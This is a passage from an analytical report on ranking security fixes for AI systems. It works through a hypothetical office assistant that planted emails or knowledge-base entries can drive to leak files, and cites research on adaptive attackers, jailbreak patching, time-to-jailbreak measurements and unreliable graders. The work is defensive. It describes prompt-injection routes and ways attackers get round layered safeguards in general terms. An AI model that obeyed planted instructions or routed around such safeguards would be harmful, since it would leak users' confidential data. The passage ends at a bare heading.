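Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate what a control achieves by changing one or two of the CVSS values for the step it protects. For example, they model a filter that cleans up prompt text as raising attack complexity from low to high. A team can use this method before it has any test results, and the assumption behind each estimate is easy to check.

But CVSS determines how big the improvement is. Moving attack complexity from low to high changes its weight from 0.77 to 0.44, so every control that counts as raising complexity removes 43% of the step's exploitability, whether it stops a tenth of attacks or nearly all of them. A second such control removes nothing more, because complexity is already high. The guardrails portfolio has three controls of this kind. The one with the lowest cost, at level 1, puts instructions and data in separately marked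 fields and would earn the full improvement alone, so a team that trusted the score would have no reason to build the other two.

Some of the comparisons between controls are also implausible. Requiring a person to approve every high-impact action counts as adding user interaction, which removes only 27%. In CVSS, that metric describes attacks that need a victim to click on something, often without suspecting anything. A clinician checking an order for mistakes is a different kind of obstacle, and marked fields seem unlikely to stop more attacks than that review generally would.

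Monitoring, logging and regular key replacement don't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that these limit the damage after a successful attack without making the attack harder, and they recommend them as additional measures. But a team that ranked fixes by score reduction would always put monitoring last.

The rule that only the hardest stage counts causes a similar problem. In the office assistant, where the steps are independent, the email filter still removes 0.025 after the allow-list is in place, but this rule could value the filter at zero. Nagaraja and Bahsi see an advantage in the rule because it helps a team avoid duplicating protection. That would be right if an attacker who succeeded at the hardest stage were certain to succeed at the others.

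Another rule can make a fix look better than it is. If at least half of the entry points are highly complex, the method treats the execution stage as highly complex too. Its handling of ties lowers the risk score, although the study calls it "conservative". In the study's small example, hardening one of two entry points makes the execution stage look 43% harder to exploit, even though the attacker can still use the other. This doesn't affect the portfolio results in the table, but it could mislead a team that used the method elsewhere.

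### Costs that don't appear in the estimate

The engineer-weeks in the running example cover only building each fix. Dewri and colleagues include five kinds of cost: installation, operation, downtime, incompatibility with other systems, and training. Fixes to AI systems can also make the product less useful, and that cost can be larger than all of these.

#### Lost usefulness

Information-flow control is a strict way to stop an AI agent from leaking data. The system attaches a sensitivity label to confidential information, and everything the agent produces after seeing it inherits the label. Rules outside the model then decide where labelled information may go. If the office assistant reads a salary file and remembers it, the label stays with the assistant, and a strict rule might later stop it from confirming a lunch appointment with a supplier. Security researchers call this spread of labels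 "label creep".

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in simulated teams of agents. Most of the experiments used 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 tool calls. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. If four of the 20 calls handle sensitive data, the loss is at least 20%, and any loss above that comes from labels spreading to other calls.

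With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the loss, compared with an ideal layout in which agents communicate directly whenever a task requires it. Arranging the agents in a ring added about three. Layouts with more direct links had smaller losses because fewer agents saw information they didn't need.

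Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But every link between agents is another channel to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. No layout eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels that are no longer necessary.

The simulation did not run any language models, and the rules wouldn't necessarily block every call made under a sensitive label. The results are therefore more useful for comparing how much work the designs lose than for estimating how much a real company would lose. They also suggest that a team can get some of the protection with less work by having one agent read salary files and a different one send email, since most messages then never carry the label. The team can make that change before it builds anything stricter.

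#### False alarms and upkeep

Filters block some harmless material, as users of Claude Fable 5 found when Anthropic widened its safety margin. Suppose the office assistant's new email filter wrongly holds back six of 600 legitimate emails a day (1%), and an employee needs five minutes to recover each one. That adds up to 125 hours over 250 working days, or about three working weeks. If the company values that time as highly as its engineers' time, the time spent on the filter in the first year doubles and its return falls from 0.074 to 0.036, which leaves the allow-list with the best return.

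However, the allow-list needs upkeep. If an engineer spends half a day a week approving new addresses, the engineering time in the first year rises from 6 weeks to 11.2, and the return falls from 0.061 to 0.033. With both corrections, file separation comes first at 0.052, assuming it needs no upkeep. It probably does need some, because somebody has to help employees who need a file that the assistant can no longer open. These figures are invented, but half an hour of lost time a day was enough to change which fix came first.

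Running costs also make the ranking depend on how long the company expects to keep the system. Over three years, the company would pay the annual upkeep three times and the construction cost once.

#### New faults

A fix can also create a weakness. Dewri and colleagues describe earlier work by Gupta and others in which each security measure covers some vulnerabilities but may introduce new ones, and the aim is to minimise both the cost and the remaining vulnerabilities.

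The smaller a fix's benefit, the less new risk the fix has to create to cancel it. Hardware keys, for example, require a procedure for operators who lose theirs, and an attacker might abuse it. If that procedure created an independent new route with a 3.6% chance of causing a leak, it would cancel the benefit of the keys. The allow-list would still be worth having unless it opened a new route with about a 40% chance of causing a leak. Before spending a week on a low-ranking fix, a team should check what the fix itself could expose.

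### Experts rank importance and cost-effectiveness

Cost changes priorities for the whole field of AI security as well as for a single product. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to assess 68 possible projects, from technical standards to government policy. Fourteen people at a workshop rated each project's importance, and seven others rated the effort it would take. The researchers then counted the existing efforts in each area and calculated

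cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The last term divides the value of a project equally among everyone working on it. If nine groups are already working on a problem, a new group gets credit for one tenth of the solution. The formula therefore estimates what one more project would add, much as marginal risk reduction does for one more fix.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
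|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Hardware that protects model data during use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level attack testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Shared library of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The importance and cost-effectiveness rankings are very different. By the raw scores, only the auditing protocols are in the top ten for both. The published top-ten lists share two other entries, information sharing and a risk framework for AI agents, because the researchers merged some related projects and adjusted the lists to avoid repetition. The resource library ranks first for cost-effectiveness but has the lowest importance score of the 20 projects with published figures. Among those 20, projects that rank higher on one measure tend to rank lower on the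 other, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. Part of this correlation comes from selection, since nearly all of the 20 were included because they did well on at least one measure.

The importance scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. As a result, a project that two experts rate 5 and eight rate 2 averages 20, while one that all ten rate 4 averages 10. The count of existing efforts also misses confidential work, so an area in which companies work secretly looks emptier than it is and seems a better investment than it is.

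Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. The lead author and several others work at Irregular, a security company that sells auditing and attack testing, which came second and third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias.

The cost-effective list is mostly guides, standards and frameworks, which a small team could begin within weeks. Much of the importance list requires new hardware, long research programmes or government action. A funder with a small budget can follow the first list and ignore most of the second. A funder with a very large budget would soon pay for all the cheap projects and still have most of its money left. Its main decision would be which large projects to support, and their low cost-effectiveness scores would be a poor reason to reject them all.

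## Does the order hold when attackers respond?

The calculations so far gave the attacker one chance at each step. But an attacker whose planted email fails to get past the filter can reword it and send another. Suppose the office assistant's attacker can try the filter 20 times while the other steps stay as they are. The present filter misses half of all planted emails, so at least one of the 20 is practically certain to pass. The better filter misses a tenth, and the chance that at least one email gets past it is still

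1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878.

With 20 tries, the chance of a leak before any fix rises from 0.455 to 0.731, and the fixes change places.

| Fix | Reduction, one try | Reduction, 20 tries | Per engineer-week, one try | Per engineer-week, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list for outbound messages | 0.369 | 0.614 | 0.061 | 0.102 |
| File separation | 0.207 | 0.346 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| Better email filter | 0.221 | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
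| Hardware keys | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Knowledge-base checks | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

The filter had the best return per engineer-week against a single try, but against 20 tries its return is less than a quarter of the allow-list's. Knowledge-base checks now achieve nothing, because the attacker is sure to get in by email anyway. The cut set of the filter, knowledge-base checks and hardware keys left a 0.089 chance of a leak against a single try. Against 20 tries, it leaves a 0.636 chance, compared with 0.084 for the allow-list and hardware keys.

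A handful of retries has the opposite effect. The better filter removes 0.334 against three tries, more than it does against one, because three tries would probably get past the old filter but not the new one. The filter still gives the best return up to five tries, and the allow-list overtakes it at the sixth. To hold an attacker with 20 tries to the one-in-ten chance it had planned for, the team would need a filter that missed only about one planted email in 190.

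### What a second try can change

The better filter and the allow-list both bring their step down to 0.1, but the filter misses one planted email in ten, while the allow-list fails in one campaign in ten. Each new wording gives the attacker another chance to get past the filter. The allow-list may fail because it happens to include an address that the attacker controls. If it doesn't include one, sending more emails won't help the attacker.

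A team needs to know whether its figure applies to each email or to the whole campaign. If the assistant can ask an employee to approve a new address, each request is another chance for a careless click, and the allow-list starts to behave like the filter. If every step gave the attacker a fresh chance with each email, the allow-list would cut the chance of a leak by email over 20 tries from almost 1 to 0.558, and the filter would cut it to 0.776. The reduction per engineer-week would then be practically the same, at 0.074 for the allow-list and 0.075 for the filter. Most of the allow-list's advantage therefore comes from holding for the whole campaign.

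Test results often don't show whether a filter's misses are random or consistent. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks might miss any given attack a tenth of the time, or it might always miss the same tenth of attacks. Testers can tell which by sending each attack several times, then sending reworded versions, and reporting how often at least one of 20 attempts gets through.

### Attackers who vary their attempts

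Automated attacks have mostly been repetitive. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that worms and networks of hijacked computers make enormous numbers of attempts, but the attempts are so alike that they typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. Twenty copies of one email count as roughly one try, so the 0.221 for the filter would be about right. AI could make each attempt different, and 20 emails would then count as 20 separate tries.

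For a system with n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p, Lohn gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past them all:

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a breach. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the risk at that level against a million attempts. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in attacks.

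This is encouraging only if the defences are independent, and AI safeguards often aren't. Few AI products have anywhere near 25 separate defences.

Attackers who learn are harder to stop. Lohn also considers one who, having beaten a defence once, can beat it every time. On average this attacker fails

n × (1 − p) ÷ p

times before getting through everything. For two defences that each fail 2% of the time, that is 98 failures. An attacker who learned nothing, and had to beat both in the same attempt, would need 2,500 attempts on average. Against such an attacker the layers multiply each other's effect, but against one who learns they only add up.

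If an attacker gets only one try, halving the failure rate of any layer in a chain halves the risk. Against an attacker who learns, the team gains more by strengthening a layer that is already strong, provided the engineering time is similar. Cutting a layer's failure rate from 2% to 1% adds an average of 50 failed attempts before the attacker gets through it, while cutting one from 50% to 25% adds two.

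Extra failed attempts protect a system only if someone notices them. In Lohn's combined model, each attempt has some chance of being detected, and the defender then removes the attacker and repairs whatever was broken. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that any attacker succeeds is under 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed for each, or the detection rate lowers that chance to roughly one in 100 million.

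Attackers may share what they learn, which would make later attacks easier, but a repair made after one attack may also stop others who were relying on the same hole. The model leaves out both effects. It also assumes that all 15 defences fail independently, so its tiny final figure is much less believable than its general point about detection.

The office assistant's team could apply that point with little effort. Suppose the team notices one blocked email in five and permanently blocks the sender. An attacker with unlimited tries then gets past the old filter with probability 0.833 and past the better one with probability 0.357. The better filter would remove 0.263 of risk, or 0.088 per engineer-week, compared with 0.089 for the allow-list. Watching the filter's alerts therefore makes up for nearly all that the better filter lost to retries. However, an attacker may come back under another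 name and would then count as a new attacker.

### Attackers who change route

Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, study an attacker who can also switch between attack paths partway through. Several chains of controls lead to the same target, and the attacker has to beat every control on one chain, in order. The defender decides how long each attempt on each control takes, for instance by making people wait after a wrong password. Delays also annoy legitimate users, so the defender has a fixed total delay to divide among the controls.

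After each failed attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding at that control stays the same or falls, and after a set number of failures the control locks permanently. If the attacker reaches the target after time T, the reward is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which the reward loses value. The defender chooses the delays that minimize the best possible attacker's expected reward.

In a small example, an attacker can choose between two routes, each protected by one control. The first route has a 0.8 chance of success, which falls to 0.6 after a failed attempt, and the second has a 0.7 chance. The attacker's best plan is to try the first route and switch to the second if that fails. A defender who assumed that attackers stay on one route would misjudge this attack.

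As routes are added, the number of situations the attacker might face soon becomes too large to list. For 100 chains of the size the researchers tested, it is roughly 15^100. The researchers avoid listing them all by using the Gittins index, a mathematical score for choosing between competing projects. Each chain's score depends only on its own state, and the attacker's best next move is always to attack the chain with the highest score.

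The score is the size of a guaranteed offer that would just persuade the attacker to give up on that chain. For a control that leads straight to the target, it is

index = d × p ÷ (1 − d × (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the next attempt works and d = e^(−λ × delay) is the discount for the time it takes. Take λ as 0.1 per hour and two such controls with one-hour delays. If the attacker has a 0.3 chance per attempt on one and 0.2 on the other, the indices are 0.74 and 0.66, so the attacker starts with the easier one. Doubling its delay lowers its index to 0.58, and the attacker goes to the other. Any further delay on the easier control is then largely wasted until the other catches up.

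#### Planning for the wrong attacker

Ling and colleagues compared defences designed against this ideal attacker with defences designed against a greedy one, who always takes the best immediate chance. They tested both designs against the ideal attacker, using three, five or eight chains of three controls with randomly chosen success rates. The ideal attacker earned 1.2 to 2.6 times as much against the defences built for the greedy attacker.

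The defender's false confidence was sometimes worse than the loss from planning for the wrong attacker. In one setting with eight chains, the defence looked strong because the greedy attacker's expected reward was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ideal attacker got 0.70 against the same defence, but would have got 0.39 against a defence designed for the ideal attacker.

Some of this gap may come from the optimisation. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not find the best defence against a greedy attacker, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to it. They also prove that when each route has only one control, a greedy attacker who picks whatever is most likely to succeed is the ideal attacker. A simple model of the attacker is therefore good enough for some systems, but not for the office assistant, because every route through it has at least two steps.

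#### Routes that share a gateway

Separate chains can't represent routes that meet, as the office assistant's email and knowledge-base routes do. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the method to graphs built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. The office assistant's graph has this form because both entry routes lead to the files and then to the outbound step, while the console is a separate route alongside them.

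Their example shows why the joins matter. An attacker can take a route that always works, takes 2.5 units of time and is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.082. Or the attacker can spend one unit getting through a gateway, which also always works and gives access to 20 more controls. The attacker can try each of these controls only once, and each attempt takes 0.1 units and has a one in ten chance of working.

The attacker passes the gateway once and then has 20 tries, which brings the chance of success to 0.878, the same as for 20 emails against the better filter. The attack is therefore worth 0.177. An analyst who drew it as 20 separate routes, each with its own gateway, would value each route at only 0.033, for a one-in-ten chance after 1.1 units of time. The slow route would then seem best, and the analyst would value the attack at less than half its true worth. A defender who trusted that drawing would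 add delay to the slow route, which a good attacker already avoids.

The practical advice for the office assistant is to look for steps that an attacker must take however the attack began. Adding an hour of delay at the outbound step slows the attacker by an hour, whether the instruction came by email or through the knowledge base. Splitting that hour between the two entrances slows the attacker by half an hour at most, and neither option addresses the console.

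Cut sets have a related weakness, since a set that is optimal against a fixed pattern of attack can still leave a good way round. Shin, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Optimal Defense*, tested an adaptive attacker against sets of defences chosen by an exact optimisation method under various budgets. The adaptive attacker consistently did better than attackers that moved partly at random, because it found efficient detours.

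#### What the games leave out

In both security games, failure never improves the attacker's chances. That fits a login page that locks after several wrong passwords, but not Lohn's attacker, who learns from failure, or a person who rewrites a jailbreak after every refusal. Ling and colleagues do prove that if each route has a single control that gets easier to defeat with every attempt, the attacker should choose one route and stay on it. They don't pursue this case further because they consider it uncommon among security controls, but it may be much more common among AI safeguards.

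The defender in these games can also divide delay in any proportion, while an engineering team has to build a whole allow-list or none. Tan and colleagues show that finding the best attack becomes NP-hard if the attacker needs several things in any order, such as a stolen password and a forged approval.

Their tests measure how fast the calculation runs. It produced the indices for every test network in under 15 seconds, while a standard solver hit a 15-minute limit each time. Two of the networks, with 11 and 12 controls, came from published models of real attacks, but nobody used the results to defend a working system. A team with five fixes would probably benefit most from making a habit of asking where the attacker would go next.

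### Testing a rule on past attacks

A patching rule that would have stopped many past attacks may do worse against an attacker who responds, because in a replay the recorded attacker keeps going for the same flaws after the defender has patched them. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates an attacker who can't see the whole system, but probes it, notes which exploits work and watches for signs of new defences before choosing the next target. The defender scores each flaw by the expected financial loss divided by the cost of the patch, and adjusts the scores as attacks and threat reports come in.

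This could happen with the office assistant. Suppose every attack in the company's logs came by email, and the team has already built the better email filter. If the team replays those attacks, each now succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. File separation would halve that probability, but knowledge-base checks would not change it, because no recorded attack used the knowledge base.

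An attacker who can choose any single route will, with the better filter in place, choose the knowledge base, which gives a 0.144 chance of success. File separation and knowledge-base checks would each reduce the attacker's best chance to 0.072. The checks take two engineer-weeks and file separation takes four, yet a replay ranks file separation first.

Some attackers don't respond this way. Criminals who attack thousands of companies at once have to buy or develop each new technique, and have little reason to do so while the old one still works on enough victims. A replay may be a fair test against them, but it is a poor one against somebody who wants this particular company's salary files. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and EPSS both rest on past exploitation, so they too probably serve a team better against mass attackers.

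### Waiting for the attacker to find the weak point

If attackers always move to the easiest route left, a team could find that route by watching where they attack. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this as the "iterated weakest link". In their model, a defender protects one asset against 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and in every round uses the cheapest attack still open, provided it is profitable.

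They compared a defender who must choose all the defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences at the start, no later additions | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, additions allowed | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

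At the lowest nonzero level of uncertainty, waiting lets more attacks through but wastes less money, raising the return on security spending from 31% to 53%. At the higher levels, a defender with only one chance to invest spends nothing, because any particular defence is too likely to be in the wrong place. Being able to react later makes investing worthwhile. Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach is sometimes a side effect of a sensible strategy and not evidence of carelessness.

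Their real example is payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected. But fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen. Losses on those purchases rose far above the forecast, and many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments too.

This more or less worked because a bank can absorb a good deal of card fraud while it works out the next fix. The defender in the model can absorb losses too. Each successful attack costs $25,000, half of the $50,000 that the $1 million asset earns each round. A defender who can't survive the first loss has no later round in which to apply what they learned.

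Suppose five routes each take three engineer-weeks to close, and attackers will use only one of them, but nobody knows which. Closing all five in advance takes 15 engineer-weeks. Waiting for an attack and then closing that route takes three, so waiting is better if the attack does less damage than the other 12 engineer-weeks are worth. A leaked lunch schedule would do less damage than that. Leaked salary files might do more, and a leak of the full customer database almost certainly would. Severity ratings can therefore help a team decide which routes to close before an attack.

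Waiting also works only if the company notices the attack. A thief who copies files through the assistant may leave no obvious sign, so the company bears the loss and learns nothing. Some fixes also take too long to leave until after an attack. Böhme and Moore found that, at moderate uncertainty, large upfront costs make it worthwhile to build more defences in advance.

They add that their model counts only the defender's losses. That matters a great deal for jailbreaks, which usually harm people other than the developer. A developer could find it cheapest to wait for misuse and then patch, while earlier action would have left the public much better off.

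### How much effort do AI safeguards add?

AI developers already do some waiting and fixing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that looks for new jailbreaks that people are using and trains them away every 24 hours. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can then benefit from it for only a few requests before it stops working, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of their plan. This limits the size of the first loss, which the wait-and-fix strategy requires.

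Patching jailbreaks as they appear also complicates testing. Professional testers have a prepared set of harmful requests and could run all of them through a new jailbreak within a day. A real attacker would have no reason to do that. The proposed remedy is to patch after 24 hours or after a fixed number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most that a real user might benefit from in a day.

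The time needed to find a jailbreak has changed a lot. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours. But the team had broken every model it had tried, and its attacks had improved along with the defences. A December 2025 UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also states that safeguards are improving and that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

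Results from 2026 fit the same pattern, including the institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI's wide range of cost estimates.

Davies attributes most of the gain to deliberate effort by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and much less to models becoming more capable. The protection is therefore strong only where developers have made that effort. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Between developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. An attacker who wants a particular kind of help can often get it by switching to another developer's model, so one developer's fix may reduce the harm done with its own model much more than it reduces total harm.

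Hours of expert work are a rough measure, as Davies says, and how much they matter depends on who is attacking. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 990 give up within an hour while ten keep going for weeks, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break stops 99% of them. Few fixes would prevent more harm if all 1,000 would have done similar damage. But if nearly all the expected damage comes from the ten, the safeguard only delays it by seven hours. The next engineer-week should then go to catching the attacker during those hours, or to a fix that repeated attempts won't break, such as removing an agent's permission to act.

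Slowing attackers down and patching jailbreaks quickly are more effective in combination. A universal jailbreak is useful to an attacker because, once found, it works on many requests. If the developer reliably patches each one within a day, a determined attacker has to find a new one every day, and each search takes seven hours instead of ten minutes. Both defenses depend on the developer being able to monitor how people use the model and change it afterwards. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can do neither, and attackers can remove the safeguards directly. Davies reports much less progress on protecting these models.

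## How far can a ranking be trusted when its numbers are guesses?

The email filter has the best return of the office assistant's five fixes if the allow-list takes six engineer-weeks, as estimated. If the allow-list takes five, the two fixes tie, since 0.221 ÷ 3 and 0.369 ÷ 5 both round to 0.074. If it takes less than five, the allow-list leads. An error of one week in six is enough to change the first choice, and few software teams can estimate their work that accurately.

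### Which estimates matter?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest version varies one estimate at a time to find the value at which the decision switches.

| Estimate | Value used | Value at which filter and allow-list tie |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the allow-list | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Cost of the better filter | 3 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Planted emails that pass the present filter | 50% | 38% |
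| Planted emails that pass the better filter | 10% | 17% |
| Chance of a planted instruction in the knowledge base | 20% | 29% |

No other estimate can reverse the order by itself. The chance that the assistant can read confidential files affects both fixes equally, and so do all the estimates about the console. Even a perfect allow-list would return only 0.069 per week, so a better estimate of its reliability can't change this choice.

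Two errors can also change the ranking together when neither would alone. For example, the allow-list would lead if it took 5.5 weeks and the better filter missed 14% of planted emails. If every fix took 20% longer than planned, the ranking would stay the same, but the allow-list would need 7.2 weeks and no longer fit into a seven-week budget.

When two fixes are nearly tied, picking the wrong one may do little harm because both give about the same return. A wrong time estimate can do more. With seven weeks, the best set is the allow-list and hardware keys, which stays ahead of the combination of the filter, knowledge-base checks and keys as long as the allow-list fails in fewer than about 18% of campaigns. But if the allow-list needs eight weeks, the team could reach its deadline with an unfinished control and the original 0.455 chance of a leak. That risk is a good reason to split a large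 fix into parts that each give some protection.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose the team thinks the allow-list could take from four to nine weeks and the better filter could miss from 5% to 25% of planted emails, with every value in each range equally likely. A Monte Carlo simulation can draw a pair of values thousands of times and record which fix has the better return each time. The filter has the better return in about 62% of the draws, so the preference for fixing it first is fairly weak.

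*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models AI-assisted cyberattacks by running a simulation separately for each expert's estimates and then pooling the results, so disagreement between experts widens the final range instead of being averaged out.

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a similar step for scoring weaknesses in AI systems. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of weaknesses. To calculate a score, they multiply likelihood by impact, adjust for factors such as regulation and where the system runs, and finish with a simulation. They argue that fixed scores make AI risks look more stable than they are. But a simulation can show only the uncertainty that people put into it. If the team's range for the allow-list had been five to seven weeks, varying that time alone would never have put the allow-list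 ahead, however many draws the program made.

### When is a test worth more than a fix?

A test helps set priorities if its result could change what the team does. Its value is how much lower the expected risk is if the team chooses after seeing the result rather than now.

Take the plan to build the allow-list and hardware keys in seven weeks. The plan works much less well if the assistant can also send data out by loading images from the web. If the team puts the chance of that image route at 20%, the expected chance of a leak under this plan is

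(0.8 × 0.052) + (0.2 × 0.181) = 0.078.

The filter, knowledge-base checks and keys would leave 0.089, so the team would choose the allow-list. Now suppose an afternoon's test could settle whether the image route exists. The team would keep its plan if the route didn't exist and switch to the other three fixes if it did:

(0.8 × 0.052) + (0.2 × 0.091) = 0.060.

The test lowers the expected chance of a leak by 0.018. That is more than half the reduction from the hardware keys once the allow-list is in place, and the keys take a week to install. If the test also took a week, the team would have no time for the keys alongside the allow-list, and the expected chance would be 0.087, which is worse than not testing. Both plans include the keys, so the team can install them first and wait for the test result before making the larger decision.

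#### Test results are estimates too

If a red team sends 20 planted emails and two get past a filter on trial, the filter's measured miss rate is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which includes the 17% at which the allow-list overtakes the filter in the ranking. With 20 misses in 200 emails, the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%. That is low enough to keep the filter ahead, provided the emails resemble what a real attacker would send.

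Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how consistently AI graders make this decision in tests of defences against jailbreaks. When the same grader judged an identical prompt twice, its verdicts differed in 4.7% of pairs. Two different graders agreed on 78% to 87% of responses in the main tests, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.33 and 0.59. They agreed on only 66% of responses to prompts that attackers had tuned against a different defence. Errors of this size can't explain a gap between breach rates of 3% and 74%, but they could easily change the order of defences with similar scores.

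*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders with human judgements and found that the choice of grader is an important source of variation. People can do better with clear criteria. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two people independently labelled a fifth of 600 sampled jailbreak attempts and agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. If a grader misjudges 5% of blocked attacks and 5% of successful ones, a filter that misses 10% of attacks will appear to miss 14%, because more blocked attacks are graded as successful than the reverse. The office assistant's team can avoid most of these errors by testing for an outcome that a program can check, such as whether a marked file reached an outside address.

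### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid numbers by placing each risk in a grid of likelihood against severity, where the colour of the cell sets the priority. The grid can put risks in the wrong order even when everybody places them correctly.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might split likelihood and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5. It rates a risk low if both are low, and medium if only one is high.

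| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Risk A is more than twice as large as risk B, but B gets the higher priority. In both rows, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. If every risk followed that pattern, every risk rated medium would be smaller than every risk rated low, and a team would do better choosing at random than following the ratings. Cox's argument applies when severe events tend to be rare, which is common, partly because people have already worked to make them less likely.

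The cause is that risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a more severe risk must have a lower probability to give the same product, while the cells have straight sides. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge leaves some points in the green cell with more risk than some in the red. A matrix that reliably separates its highest risks from its lowest therefore needs at least one colour in between. Two further conditions of the same kind leave only one possible colouring for a three-by-three grid, with green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere. Even that grid can't rank two risks of the same colour, and Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously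 compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix never ranked a smaller risk above a larger one. The researchers produced such reversals only after adding four artificial risks based on a curve they had fitted to the data. The real data confirmed the poor resolution, because the "low" category included risks that differed a thousandfold.

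Their matrix probably did well partly because each category covered a tenfold range. On this logarithmic scale, risks of equal size lie on a straight diagonal, which a grid can approximate much better than it can a curve. A team that has to use a matrix should probably build it this way and treat its output as a rough sorting into groups.

### How far do experts disagree?

The inputs to a matrix or a severity score are also less stable than they look. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. The users had an average of 6.5 years of experience with the system.

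The worst disagreement was over scope, the metric for whether damage can spread beyond the flawed component. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants chose one answer and 40% the other. At that rate, two scorers picked at random would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. For flaws that let an attacker store malicious code on a web page, 58% thought that an attack needs some action by a user. Most of the rest thought it doesn't, because they didn't count visiting the page as an action.

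Different answers on scope and user interaction can change a flaw's priority. The SAP flaw that CISA listed in November 2026 scored 6.5. Under the formulas that Hellsten and colleagues set out, changing only those two answers would give it 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, and 7.2 is rated "high" instead of "medium". FIRST dropped scope as a separate metric in version 4 of CVSS, which should remove one source of confusion, but many scores in use still come from version 3.

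People also disagreed with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 participants each rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% gave at least one a different severity class. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed class, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. That near-even split looks more like noise than people learning or becoming stricter. Averaging several people's scores would therefore help with part of the problem, but it can't fix a question that scorers interpret in two different ways.

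Years of experience made no measurable difference to how well people scored vulnerabilities. Knowing the official rules helped, but about 30% had never consulted them. Most participants found CVSS useful, even though nearly all of them knew that scores differ between people.

### Can people learn to estimate better?

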